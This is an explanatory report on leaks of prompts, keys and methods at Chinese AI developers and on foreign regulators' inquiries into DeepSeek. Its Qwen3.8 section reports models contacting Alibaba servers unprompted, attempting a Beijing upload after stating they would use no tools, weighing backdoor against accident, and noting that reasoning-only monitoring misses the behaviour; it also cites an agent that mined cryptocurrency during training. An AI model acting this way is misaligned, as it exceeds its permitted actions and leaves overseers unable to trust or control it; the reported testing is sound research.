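# Information leaks at Chinese AI companies and their effect on relations between states

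## What can leak from an AI company, and who in China is responsible for stopping it?

Chinese companies build some of the world's most widely used AI models, and they collect a great deal of other people's information in running them. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to check a contract gives the company the contract, and a programmer who asks for help with a bug gives it part of the code. The companies also hold their own secrets, such as passwords, source code and unreleased models. A leak happens when any of this information reaches someone its owner did not intend to share it with, through theft, carelessness or a transfer the owner did not know about.

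The companies have customers around the world. In October 2026, Chinese models held the top three places on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, according to *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*, a Reuters story in The Standard.

Seven developers matter most here. DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, became famous in early 2025 with its R1 model. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), R1's success set off a fall in the chip maker Nvidia's shares that was the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes the Qwen models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes Kimi. MiniMax, which listed its shares in Hong Kong in 2026, makes consumer apps and models that handle several types of data. Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai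 abroad, makes the GLM models. The phone maker Xiaomi makes the MiMo models, and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes the Doubao chatbot and the workplace messaging platform Feishu.

### Four things that can leak

A leak of user conversations mostly harms people outside the company, both those who typed the prompts (the text, files or code that a user or program sends to a model) and anyone whose details the prompts contain. Such leaks often happen without a break-in. Cybernews' *Millions could be exposed as AI chatbots spill data* describes how Vyro AI, a Pakistani maker of chat and image apps, left a log database open on the internet. The database exposed 116 gigabytes of live logs, including users' prompts. Search engines that index connected devices had listed it about two months before researchers found it.

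Vyro's logs also contained login tokens, which an attacker could use to take over an account and read its whole chat history. These tokens are operating secrets, a class that also includes the passwords, keys, logs and settings a company needs to run its service. Losing them harms the company first, but a working key usually gives access to something else. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) reports that an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI left a key in public code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The key gave access to at least 60 private or specially adapted models, some of them unreleased and some apparently trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla. GitGuardian, a firm that scans for such mistakes, warned the employee on 2 March 2025, but the key still worked on 30 April.

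Code and training methods are harder to guard because they exist in so many places. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US research organisation RAND, lists 44 ways an outsider could obtain them. The 20 experts who took part rated recruiting insiders and other human routes as highly feasible even for weak adversaries. A training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, but some of the most valuable ideas fit into a few sentences, and an engineer can give one away at a conference or a party. The developer then loses its lead over rivals, which governments increasingly regard as a national advantage. A stolen training method is of little direct use to anyone without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, though a thief who lacks these could still sell it to someone better equipped.

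Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model without the developer's monitoring. RAND (2024) chose weights as the asset most in need of protection because they are the product of everything already spent on the model, which for OpenAI's GPT-4 was a reported $78 million in training costs. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, so a company has a fair chance of noticing someone copying them, but not of noticing an employee pass on an idea from memory. Even so, the weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked online in 2023, and those of a model from the French company Mistral leaked in 2024, in both cases apparently through outsiders to whom the company had given access.

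A stolen weight file gives the thief one model that is ready to use, but a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out. Some methods are therefore more valuable than any single model. This matters a good deal in China, where many developers give their weights away.

### What changes when the weights are public

An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax, Zhipu and Xiaomi have released models this way, while ByteDance has generally kept its strongest ones private. Most leading US developers keep their best models closed, so customers send requests to the company's servers without getting a copy of the model.

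Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows why a company might publish a model's weights for commercial reasons. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot unveiled the 2.8-trillion-parameter model on 17 July 2026 and had to stop taking new subscribers three days later because it lacked computing power. It still planned to publish the weights within the month. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told the magazine that publishing weights lets a developer short of chips use other companies' existing hardware while still selling access itself.

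RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies of a public model, because nobody can steal what its owner has published. But much about the model can stay secret. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, stresses in the same Scientific American article that "open weight" does not mean "open source", because the developer may disclose nothing about the training data or how the model was made. Experts can infer part of the method from the weights, but not what the company tried and abandoned. When DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at $5.6 million, it noted that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. Competitors would like to see that earlier work, as well as the weights of the next model before its release.

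Users' prompts can also leak, even when a model's weights are public. People who use Kimi through Moonshot's app or its API (the interface through which software sends requests to a model) send Moonshot everything they enter, while a company that downloads Kimi and runs it on its own machines need not send Moonshot anything. The risk to the user is very different, although the weights are identical.

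### The path of one request

A coding agent is a program that lets a model read files and run commands. Suppose a programmer in Germany uses one with a MiniMax model to repair a payment system. The agent puts the relevant files into the prompt, along with any database password they contain.

A prompt often goes first to a model router such as OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many companies that run models. Developers like routers because one account and one key reach all the models, often at lower cost. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that a router ends the encrypted connection from the user and opens a new one to the next company, so it holds the full prompt and answer in readable form. Routers need this access to work, but a dishonest one can exploit it. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues,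 who found routers in use that could steal secrets or tamper with the commands a model sends back.

OpenRouter says it doesn't store prompts or answers by default. Customers can switch on logging, or let the company use their text in return for a 1% discount. It samples a small number of prompts to sort them by subject, without linking them to an account. It also screens requests to detect child sexual abuse material, which it may keep. It records metadata for every request, such as length and response time.

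The router then picks a host, meaning a company that runs the model on its own hardware. For an open-weight model, this can be any firm with enough chips, and OpenRouter notes that each host has its own policy on storing prompts and training on them. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* summarises two hosts' disclosures of breaches, both made in November 2026. Together AI said that a coding agent had exposed one of its credentials on GitHub, and that an outsider had used it to download stored samples of prompts to MiniMax, GLM and Kimi models. Phala said that an attacker had broken into a server handling requests for a DeepSeek model. By these accounts, the prompts to these Chinese models leaked from the hosts.

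Some hosts pass requests on to the model's developer. Atlas Cloud, a US provider, did so openly with MiniMax and chose MiniMax's data centres in Singapore to keep its customers' data out of China. Novita, another host, said that a configuration error had sent some of its requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own API for more than five months. AI companies commonly store the prompts they receive for safety checks, troubleshooting or training, for periods that run from days to indefinitely, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. MiniMax has said that its security system collected web links from messages and automatically opened some of them to look for threats, but it denies having kept full conversations. A programmer who knows that a server is in Singapore therefore still knows little about who can read the data on it.

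The developer can also send the prompt on to a competitor's model. The answer then passes back through the same companies, each of which can copy it, and the programmer cannot tell from the outside which model produced it.

To limit this copying, the industry offers zero data retention, a provider's promise not to store prompts and answers after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes that promise to eligible business customers. Other providers do not make it for every model. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, keeps business customers' data on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days. Anthropic keeps these records to catch misuse.

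The promise of zero retention also covers less than its name suggests. OpenRouter does not count temporary copies in a host's working memory as retention, and its setting does not apply to add-on tools such as web search, whose operators follow their own rules. If OpenRouter cannot establish a host's policy, it treats the host as one that stores prompts and trains on them, but for customers' private connections it accepts a declaration of zero retention without checking it. No retention policy can stop a thief from reading a prompt while the server is processing it. Researchers at the US security firm Dragos tested the promise in 2026 by planting fake secrets, including links, in prompts. Strangers opened some of the links even when the request had carried a no-storage instruction.

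### Information going out, capabilities coming in

Information that leaks from Chinese AI companies includes users' prompts, code and unreleased models. News reports often don't distinguish these leaks from the transfer of abilities from US models to the companies, which happens mostly through distillation.

In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to imitate its answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over distillation that the teacher's owner has forbidden. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses the term "illicit distillation" only for covert extraction on an industrial scale. In February 2026 the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of it. The labs allegedly reached Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China, through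 resellers that ran tens of thousands of accounts at once (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic competes with these firms, and its evidence comes largely from its own records. Some critics also found the complaint hypocritical, given how freely AI developers have trained on copyrighted books.

Distillation does not have to expose the Chinese company's customers. Anthropic's largest case, against Alibaba, concerns about 151 million exchanges meant to draw out Claude's reasoning. Anthropic does not allege in that case that Alibaba passed on its own users' conversations.

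A company relays when it passes a user's request to another company's model without telling the user. Information then moves in both directions, because the other company receives the prompt and the relaying company receives the answer, which it may save as training material. Anthropic, a US company, alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek relayed requests to its model Claude, sending it conversations from Chinese users who believed they were using a Chinese model. Some of those users were allegedly doing police or military work.

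Resellers inside China can also move information both ways. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, an article based on research by the think tank ChinaTalk, describes middlemen who sell Chinese developers access to Claude for as little as a tenth of the usual price, then record the requests and sell the logs. The research relies largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined 17 unofficial services of this kind, which have customers well beyond China, and found signs that some sellers had substituted a different model for the one buyers were paying for.

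### The Chinese authorities

Chinese law makes the company that holds data primarily responsible for protecting it. Four government bodies oversee that work, each covering a different part of the problem.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet and data regulator, is the agency most directly concerned with user conversations. It enforces the rules on personal information, registers chatbots that serve the public, and assesses whether a company may send "important data" abroad, a legal category for data whose leak could harm national security or the public interest. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology supervises telecommunications and much of manufacturing, including data security in those sectors. Makers of network products must also report software flaws to the ministry within two days of learning about them, so it is the agency most directly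 concerned with exposed servers and other technical failures.

Responsibility for methods and unpublished models lies more with the Ministry of Commerce, which runs China's export controls and can require a licence before a company transfers listed technology to foreigners. The Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, handles espionage abroad and counterintelligence at home. It becomes involved when officials suspect that an insider has sold secrets or that state secrets have reached a foreign power.

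One incident can concern several of these agencies. If a Chinese police contractor's prompt ends up on a US company's servers, it may breach the rules on personal information and data exports, which concerns the CAC, and it may expose secrets, which concerns the Ministry of State Security. Chinese privacy law also covers foreigners' personal information when a company handles it inside China, but the German programmer's files may have passed through a US router and a data centre in Singapore, and European regulators have their own claim to ask what happened to them.

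## What data, code and models have leaked from Chinese AI developers?

On 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1, the cloud-security firm Wiz announced that it had found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet. The database contained users' chats and some of DeepSeek's keys. This is one of the best-documented leaks from a Chinese AI developer because Wiz published each step its researchers took.

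### DeepSeek's open database

Wiz's researchers first found about 30 DeepSeek web addresses that anyone could reach. Most led to harmless pages, such as the chatbot, a status page and instructions for programmers. Web servers normally receive visitors through two numbered channels, ports 80 and 443. The researchers tried other ports and found two open ones that led to a ClickHouse database, a type that companies use to store and search very large collections of logs. The database required no password, and the researchers found it "within minutes" of starting, Fortune (2025) reported.

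ClickHouse lets people query a database from a web browser. Wiz's researchers listed the tables and found one with more than a million log entries, the earliest from 6 January 2025. The entries included chats in plain text, API keys, the names of internal services and the folder structure of DeepSeek's servers. Logs also record technical events, and one conversation can produce many entries, so the number of entries does not show how many chats the table held. Wiz did not publish how many people were affected.

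The open page gave visitors full control over the database, so they could have changed or deleted its contents as well as read them. Depending on DeepSeek's settings, they might also have been able to take passwords and other files from the server. The researchers did not try this, and say they ran no intrusive queries beyond listing what was there. Nobody outside the company has therefore tested whether the rest of DeepSeek's systems were at risk.

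Wiz told DeepSeek about the database, and DeepSeek "promptly secured the exposure". The published account does not include how many hours that took or how long the database had been open. The date of the oldest entry doesn't show when the exposure began, because DeepSeek may have deleted older logs or started filling the database before connecting it to the internet.

The account also does not show whether anyone else had copied the data. An investigator would need records of who had connected to the database and what they had requested. DeepSeek is most likely to have such records, but an intruder with full control of the database could have deleted any stored in it. The researchers found the database quickly using routine methods, so others could easily have found it too, which is a reason to suspect copying but not evidence that it happened.

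Later reports can make the evidence look stronger than it is. The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Information* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classes the case as one in which harm has already occurred, but the harm it refers to is the exposure itself. The entry is based on press articles that repeated Wiz's findings, so it adds no evidence that anyone misused the chats.

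### Thefts from DeepSeek's customers

DeepSeek's sudden fame attracted criminals as well as security researchers. *The Invisible Battlefield Behind LLM Security Crisis*, a review by the Chinese security company NSFOCUS, describes two other incidents from the same winter. In both, thieves took information from users rather than from DeepSeek, though people sometimes count the incidents as DeepSeek leaks.

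In the first, someone uploaded two programs called "deepseek" and "deepseekai" to PyPI, a public library of code for the Python programming language. They looked like tools for using DeepSeek's models. When a programmer ran one, it collected passwords and keys from their computer and sent them to the attacker. The security firm Positive Technologies noticed the programs and PyPI's administrators removed them, but by then people in 17 countries had downloaded them more than 200 times.

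The second incident involved stolen API keys, whose owners get the bill for any use of them. The security firm Sysdig found people using stolen keys to run unofficial services that sold access to AI models. One service supported DeepSeek's V3 model within days of its release, and another supported R1 the day after it came out. NSFOCUS puts the total use at about 2 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that AI companies use to measure and bill usage.

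Thieves in this trade often get keys by exploiting flaws in customers' own websites and cloud accounts. Wiz found API keys in DeepSeek's open database, but the NSFOCUS review does not connect those keys to the resellers.

### Qwen's connections to Alibaba servers

Tests of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models in autumn 2026 cast doubt on companies' expectation that running an open-weight model on their own machines keeps their prompts from its developer.

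From mid-September, people running Qwen3.8 models as agents noticed requests to an Alibaba Cloud server in Singapore that appeared nowhere in their tasks. The models were trying to download files from it. Model weights cannot open a network connection by themselves, but a coding agent carries out the commands its model writes, so those commands can contact a server if the machine has internet access.

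On 26 October the Canadian AI developer Cohere reported in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a small diagnostic file to a storage container in Beijing. Cohere said it was testing the model in a sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely, and had asked it to write a rule for detecting malicious file downloads. The model instead gathered information about the machine it was running on, then attempted the upload. Just before this, it had written in its reasoning that it would use no tools.

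The sandbox had no internet connection, so nothing left it. Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* explains that the same request could have reached the server from a developer's laptop. The behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, but a service whose agents take 10 million actions a week could still produce up to 100 attempts in that time. Cohere could not tell whether someone had built the behaviour in or it was left over from training.

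Cohere has a commercial interest in its finding. It sells models to governments and businesses that want to avoid depending on foreign suppliers, and it competes with free models such as Qwen. Others therefore needed to check the finding, and several groups did so within days.

Zenity, an AI agent security firm, gave models the beginning of a command and collected 93,000 completions under varied conditions. Alibaba's server address appeared in 253 of the 31,000 completions written by Qwen3.8-27B, another model in the family, and in none of those written by two Qwen3.6 models. Vals AI, which evaluates models, searched the records of its past tests and found similar requests from three Qwen3.8 models and none from the Qwen3.7 generation. The Singapore requests are therefore real, and they seem to have begun with Qwen3.8.

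The upload to Beijing is less well supported. One group reran the test in a sandbox and published every transcript. Five of 20 runs with Flash-Next, and three of 20 with the 27B model, produced made-up web addresses, a few of which pointed to the Alibaba server. The group saw no uploads in 170 runs, but this is weak evidence against Cohere's account because such a rare event would probably not occur in so small a sample.

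Another team studied how the requests arise by running Qwen3.8-27B 512 times with the network blocked and returning a fake error message when the model tried to open a web page. In 74 runs, the model then tried the Alibaba server. Its reasoning in those runs often included looking for a stored copy of the page or going through a proxy (a go-between server), but Alibaba never came up there, and the server's address appeared only in the command.

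The team then switched off the parts of the network that seemed to produce the behaviour. Doing this while the model was reasoning made almost no difference, with 17 of 128 runs contacting the server compared with 14 when nothing was switched off. Doing it at the moment the model wrote the address stopped the requests completely. The model seems to have memorised the address and to produce it automatically when it has to supply a web link. A company that monitors only the model's reasoning would miss the behaviour.

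None of the 74 requests contained any part of the page the model was trying to read. In 47 runs, however, the model tried to send the page's full address to Jina, a public service, unrelated to Alibaba, that fetches web pages for agents. An address can itself be confidential, for example when it points to an internal document. On this evidence, the requests to Jina would have revealed more about the user's work than those to Alibaba, although the receiving server can see which machine sent even an empty request and when.

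### Accident or design?

In the newsletter *AI Under Heaven*, Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reviewed the follow-up tests. None of the testers ruled out a backdoor (a hidden behaviour deliberately trained into a model), but each thought an accident was more likely.

Qwen may have learned the address of one of Alibaba's own servers by accident during training. Developers train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and learns from whatever succeeds. If Alibaba's training machines fetched web pages through that server, Qwen would have seen its address repeatedly and could have learned to write it whenever a page failed to load. Vals AI found some support for this explanation, as the made-up links contained dates from a period when Alibaba may have been training the models in this way.

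The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* describes a precedent involving ROME, an experimental agent that research teams linked to Alibaba built on an earlier Qwen model. During ROME's reinforcement learning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised a burst of alerts about traffic from the training servers. The agent had tried to mine cryptocurrency and open hidden network connections without being told to do either. The researchers published these findings themselves. The case shows that training can accidentally produce strange network activity, but it is not direct evidence about Qwen3.8.

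A clear trigger for the Singapore requests would be good evidence that they were deliberate, because someone who builds a backdoor usually wants it to stay inactive during tests and start working under a chosen condition, such as a certain date, a phrase or the name of a target. Colville notes that Zenity did not find a clear trigger. This makes a backdoor less likely, but testers can try only a limited number of conditions and may miss a well-chosen trigger.

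The content of the requests also matters. A backdoor for stealing data has to send some eventually, and the 74 requests to Singapore contained nothing from the page. The Beijing case is harder to dismiss because the model tried to upload a file after examining its machine. The file was small and apparently harmless, but an attacker might well send a harmless file first to check that uploads work. If testers found a model selecting valuable files to upload, or putting passwords into its requests, it would be much harder to argue that the behavior was accidental.

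The storage address in Beijing to which Qwen tried to send the files did not exist, according to Le Recul's *Qwen a tenté un envoi vers Pékin pendant un test de sécurité* (2026), an article on a French site that tests AI products. This suggests that the attempt was not spying, since a spy would presumably have set up somewhere for the stolen files to go. But the missing address is also a danger, because somebody else could claim it and receive whatever Qwen models later send there.

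Alibaba could answer most of these questions by checking its own files for who controlled the Singapore server and whether the addresses appear in the records of the machines that trained Qwen3.8. Finding the addresses throughout ordinary training logs would be strong evidence of an accident. Training examples that taught the model to contact the server only under special conditions, with no use in normal work, would suggest that the behaviour was deliberate. Reuters asked Alibaba for comment outside office hours on the day Cohere published, and the company was not immediately available.

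Customers have a problem whichever explanation is right. Le Recul reports that, in a test that steered the models towards such behaviour, Cohere interpreted 23% to 36% of the answers as searches for login details. An agent that looks for passwords and also contacts unfamiliar servers could leak secrets without anyone intending it. Developers have also made more than 113,000 other models from Qwen, and nobody can be sure how all of them behave. Cutting off an agent's internet access, as Cohere did, stops the requests, but many agents need the internet to do their work.

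### Insiders and training data

In March 2025, a security researcher known as NetAskari revealed that an unsecured database held about 133,000 texts. The texts were material for a language model that flags content the Chinese government considers sensitive, including complaints about corruption and rural poverty. Some entries dated from December 2024.

The database was on a server belonging to Baidu, a search and AI company that rents computing space to many customers, so its location does not identify the owner. The researcher could not tell who had built the collection. It shows that somebody in China was preparing a language model for censorship work and had protected the material badly, but not that Baidu or any other known AI developer had leaked it.

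Employees can also leak information deliberately. In July 2025 critics accused Huawei of basing one of its Pangu models on Alibaba's Qwen. Huawei's AI laboratory denied this, saying that Pangu came from its own research and that any similarities were coincidental or reflected common industry practice, according to BTW Media. An anonymous writer who claimed to work on Pangu then published a long account online, alleging that the team had passed off rivals' models as its own.

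If the writer was an insider, they leaked confidential information about how Huawei worked, but not Pangu's code or weights. Copying Qwen would not have required theft, since Alibaba had already published its weights. The dispute was about honesty, credit and whether Huawei had respected the terms on which Alibaba shared its model. The public evidence consists of an accusation, a denial and a statement from someone whose identity nobody has confirmed.

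### Unreleased weights and the limits of disclosure

None of these incidents involved the theft of unreleased weights from a Chinese developer. Such thefts may really be rare, because many Chinese companies publish their weights soon after announcing a model and a thief would often gain only a few weeks' advantage. Weights that a company never intends to publish, such as those of ByteDance's strongest models, would be worth more to a thief.

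The absence of known cases is still weak evidence that no thefts have happened. The public learned about the leaks of Meta's and Mistral's weights because the files appeared online. A rival company or an intelligence service would have good reason to keep a stolen model secret. The developer might never notice the theft, or might choose not to disclose it.

Chinese law does not always require a company to tell the public about a leak. When personal information leaks, the privacy law requires the company to inform the authorities and the people affected, but it need not tell those people if it has taken steps that effectively prevent harm. Model weights and source code are not normally personal information, so this duty doesn't cover them. Companies with listed shares, such as MiniMax, must also tell investors about a leak if it is likely to move the share price significantly. A prosecution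 could make a theft public, but Chinese courts may hear trade secret cases in private if a party asks.

Most of the known cases became public because outsiders investigated. Wiz scanned DeepSeek's internet addresses, users monitored what Qwen was doing on their own machines, and Dragos later planted fake secrets in prompts to MiniMax. Anthropic says it found Chinese users' conversations in its own records. Outsiders can examine internet-connected servers and downloadable models, but not the private systems where a company keeps its next model, so the thefts that would worry a developer most are the least likely to become known.

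A company's fame also affects how many of its leaks become known. Wiz examined DeepSeek when excitement over R1 was at its peak, and an equally open database at a less famous company might have gone unnoticed. The number of known leaks at each company is therefore a poor guide to which one protects its data best.

| Incident | What leaked | Who found it | What is confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek database, January 2025 | Chats, API keys and technical logs, in more than a million entries | Wiz | The database needed no password, and DeepSeek closed it. Whether others copied it is unknown. |
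| Resale of access to DeepSeek, winter 2024–25 | API keys | Sysdig | Unofficial services used stolen keys. Nothing links the keys to DeepSeek's open database. |
| Censorship dataset, March 2025 | About 133,000 texts for a model that flags sensitive content | NetAskari | The database was unsecured. Its owner is unknown. |
| Pangu account, July 2025 | Alleged details of Huawei's internal work | An anonymous writer | Huawei denies copying Qwen. Nobody has confirmed who the writer is. |
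| Qwen3.8 connections, autumn 2026 | Nothing in Cohere's test, which had no internet connection | Users, then Cohere | Several groups reproduced the Singapore requests. The cause is unproven, though testers think an accident more likely. |

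## What did privacy regulators outside China find about DeepSeek?

In early 2025, privacy regulators in about a dozen countries questioned DeepSeek or began examining its app. DeepSeek had users in all of these countries but no office in any of them. The inquiries began the same week Wiz found the company's open database, but they were mainly about data that DeepSeek deliberately collected and passed on.

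A regulator outside China first has to show that its law applies. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, and South Korean regulators apply their privacy law to foreign services in a similar way. The regulator can then email the company questions, compare the answers with its privacy policy, and run the app while recording which servers it contacts. The recording shows where the data goes and, if investigators can decrypt the data, what it contains. Only the company can explain why it sent the data, and that explanation is hard to check when the regulator has no company premises to inspect.

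### South Korea traces the prompts

DeepSeek launched its service in South Korea on 15 January 2025. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), a review of governments' responses to the company, reports that the country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), sent its first questions on 31 January. The PIPC asked what happened to users' data, what legal basis DeepSeek had for using it and whether any of it went abroad. DeepSeek named a local agent on 10 February, according to Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th*.

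Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek also admitted it had given too little thought to South Korean privacy law. The PIPC expected the necessary changes to take a long time and recommended a pause. DeepSeek agreed, and its app disappeared from local app stores at 6 p.m. on 15 February. The pause stopped only new downloads, so people who already had the app could keep using it, though the PIPC advised them not to enter personal information.

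Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information* reports that by then the regulator knew DeepSeek had sent user data to ByteDance, but had not disclosed which data. The regulator opened a preliminary inspection, a procedure for checking a service when there is a high risk to personal information. The inspection took a little over two months, compared with about five for an earlier inspection of six AI services, including those of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

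The PIPC published its results on 24 April. Between 15 January and 15 February, DeepSeek had sent users' information to three companies in China and one in the United States, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). The transfers may have affected up to 1.5 million people. DeepSeek had not asked for their consent or mentioned the transfers in its privacy policy.

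One of the Chinese recipients was Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance. It received the text of users' prompts and information about their devices, networks and apps (Lee and Yim, 2025, *South Korea says DeepSeek transferred user data, prompts without consent*, Reuters). DeepSeek said it used Volcano's services to improve security and the design of its app. Device information can plausibly help with both, but the PIPC saw no need to send Volcano users' prompts.

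DeepSeek stopped sending prompts to Volcano on 10 April, nearly eight weeks after it halted downloads. Existing users' prompts may therefore have kept reaching Volcano during the inspection. The published findings do not establish what Volcano did with the prompts, and they are not evidence that ByteDance trained models on them or showed them to officials.

South Korean law lets a company send personal information abroad if the user consents. In some cases the company doesn't need consent, for example when it needs an outside firm to store or process the data to provide the service and its privacy policy discloses this. DeepSeek did not meet these conditions because it had not told its users about the transfers, so the PIPC did not have to decide whether data was safe in China. An official acknowledged in Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled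 user information* (2025) that ChatGPT also sends Korean users' data abroad.

The inspection found other failings. DeepSeek trained its models on users' prompts and gave users no way to refuse until it added an opt-out on 17 March. It barred children under 14 but never checked ages. Its privacy policy was available only in Chinese and English, and stated that the company collected "keystroke patterns and rhythms". DeepSeek told the PIPC that it had drafted this wording before deciding what to collect and had never collected such data.

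The PIPC recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had sent to Volcano, find a proper legal basis for future transfers and keep a full Korean-language policy online. If DeepSeek accepted the recommendations within ten days, they would have the force of an order, and the company would have 60 days to report what it had done. If it refused, the PIPC could open a formal investigation, according to Lee (2025), in *DeepSeek's data practices trigger regulatory action in South Korea*.

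The app returned on 28 April. The PIPC had left the timing to DeepSeek, so the return does not mean that officials had confirmed that the prompts had been deleted. Christakis and Raj write that DeepSeek accepted the recommendations and reported its compliance, while Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* describes the acceptance as partial. The PIPC planned to inspect the service at least twice a year.

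### Italy and the reach of European law

Italy's case took three days. It began on 28 January 2025, when the Garante, the Italian data protection authority, asked two DeepSeek companies what personal data they collected, from where, for what purpose and on what legal basis, whether they stored it in China, and how they trained their models.

DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. The Garante found that the app was gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but that the website still worked in Italy and people with accounts could still log in. In its subsequent order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, the Garante concluded from this that DeepSeek was offering a service to people in Italy and that European law applied.

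Most of the violations in the order follow from DeepSeek's refusal to cooperate. The company had not answered the Garante's main questions or appointed a representative in the EU, and its privacy policy was only in English and did not give a legal basis for each use of data. The Garante banned DeepSeek from processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect, while the investigation continued.

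Only one paragraph of the Italian order concerns China. DeepSeek's privacy policy said the company stored data there, and the Garante held that this broke the GDPR's safeguards, in particular Article 32, which requires security appropriate to the risk. The Garante did not explain what made the storage insecure or report any test of the app's traffic, so its decision adds little to what DeepSeek had already said about where its data went.

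Italy's ban on DeepSeek was still in force at the end of January 2026. OpenAI had faced a similar ban on ChatGPT in 2023 and got it lifted within weeks by cooperating. Christakis and Raj suggest several reasons why DeepSeek cooperated in Seoul but not in Rome. The PIPC had a record of tough enforcement, including an order to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data, and South Korea may have mattered more to DeepSeek commercially. The company also reportedly had fewer than 200 employees and was facing questions from many governments at once. But DeepSeek sent the two replies only days apart, and a shortage of staff does not explain why it admitted fault in Seoul but denied in Rome that the law applied.

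A narrower demand worked better in Greece. On 21 May 2025 the Greek regulator ordered DeepSeek to appoint an EU representative, a contact for users and authorities. DeepSeek named a firm in Vienna within a week, and the regulator closed that part of its inquiry. The order was easy to comply with and to check, but it did not change where DeepSeek kept its data.

Other European inquiries and warnings reflected concern about DeepSeek but established no new facts about how it handles data. A company with an EU office normally deals with one lead regulator, but DeepSeek had no EU office, so each country could proceed separately. Ireland's regulator sent questions on 29 January 2025 and had published no result a year later. France, Croatia and the Netherlands also began inquiries, while the Polish and Lithuanian authorities warned people to be very careful with the app. The EU's board of data protection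 authorities widened its ChatGPT task force to cover AI enforcement generally.

### Berlin goes to the app stores

Meike Kamp, the data protection commissioner for the state of Berlin, based her case on the transfer of data to China. Under the GDPR, personal data sent outside the EU must have protection equivalent to what it has inside. The EU has not declared that China's laws provide this, so Article 46(1) requires a company sending data there to supply its own safeguards, such as binding contracts, and requires that users have enforceable rights.

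On 6 May 2025 Kamp asked DeepSeek to meet these conditions, stop the transfers or withdraw its apps from German stores. DeepSeek did none of these. Kamp could have fined the company but decided against it because she could not collect the money in China, according to The Edge Singapore (2025).

On 27 June, in coordination with three other German states, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google, which, unlike DeepSeek, have offices in the EU. She used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which lets anyone report illegal content to the platform that carries it. The two companies had to review the report, but they did not have to agree with it.

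Both refused to block the app. At the end of 2025, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information was preparing a complaint against the refusals, according to its annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*. If the complaint failed, the office could take the dispute to an out-of-court settlement body. DeepSeek was still in the German app stores in January 2026.

Christakis, a law professor, doubts that Berlin's regulator chose the right rule. European guidelines say that when a foreign company collects data directly from users in the EU, this is not legally a "transfer", so Article 46 does not apply. DeepSeek would still have to keep people's data secure and tell them what it does with it, and on this view the Garante had a stronger legal basis in citing the article on security.

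One possible answer to this objection is that, according to Berlin's statement, DeepSeek also passes users' data to other Chinese companies that process it on its behalf. This can count as a transfer even if the original collection did not. Berlin's case would then depend on who these companies are and what they receive. The PIPC published this kind of detail, but Berlin's statement does not include it.

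### Can the Chinese state read the data?

DeepSeek says that it stores users' data in China, and the PIPC found that the company sent prompts to another company there. Kamp said that Chinese officials have "extensive access rights" to personal data held by Chinese companies. That is a conclusion about the law, and the published findings from Seoul, Rome and Berlin include no case in which officials asked DeepSeek for a user's chats.

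The argument starts from China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The Data Security Law of 2021 also requires companies to cooperate when police or state security agencies need data for an investigation, subject to an approval procedure. DeepSeek has to obey both laws. It would be unlikely to defeat a demand for data in court and would probably have to keep the demand secret. The lack of any known demand is therefore only weak evidence that none has been made.

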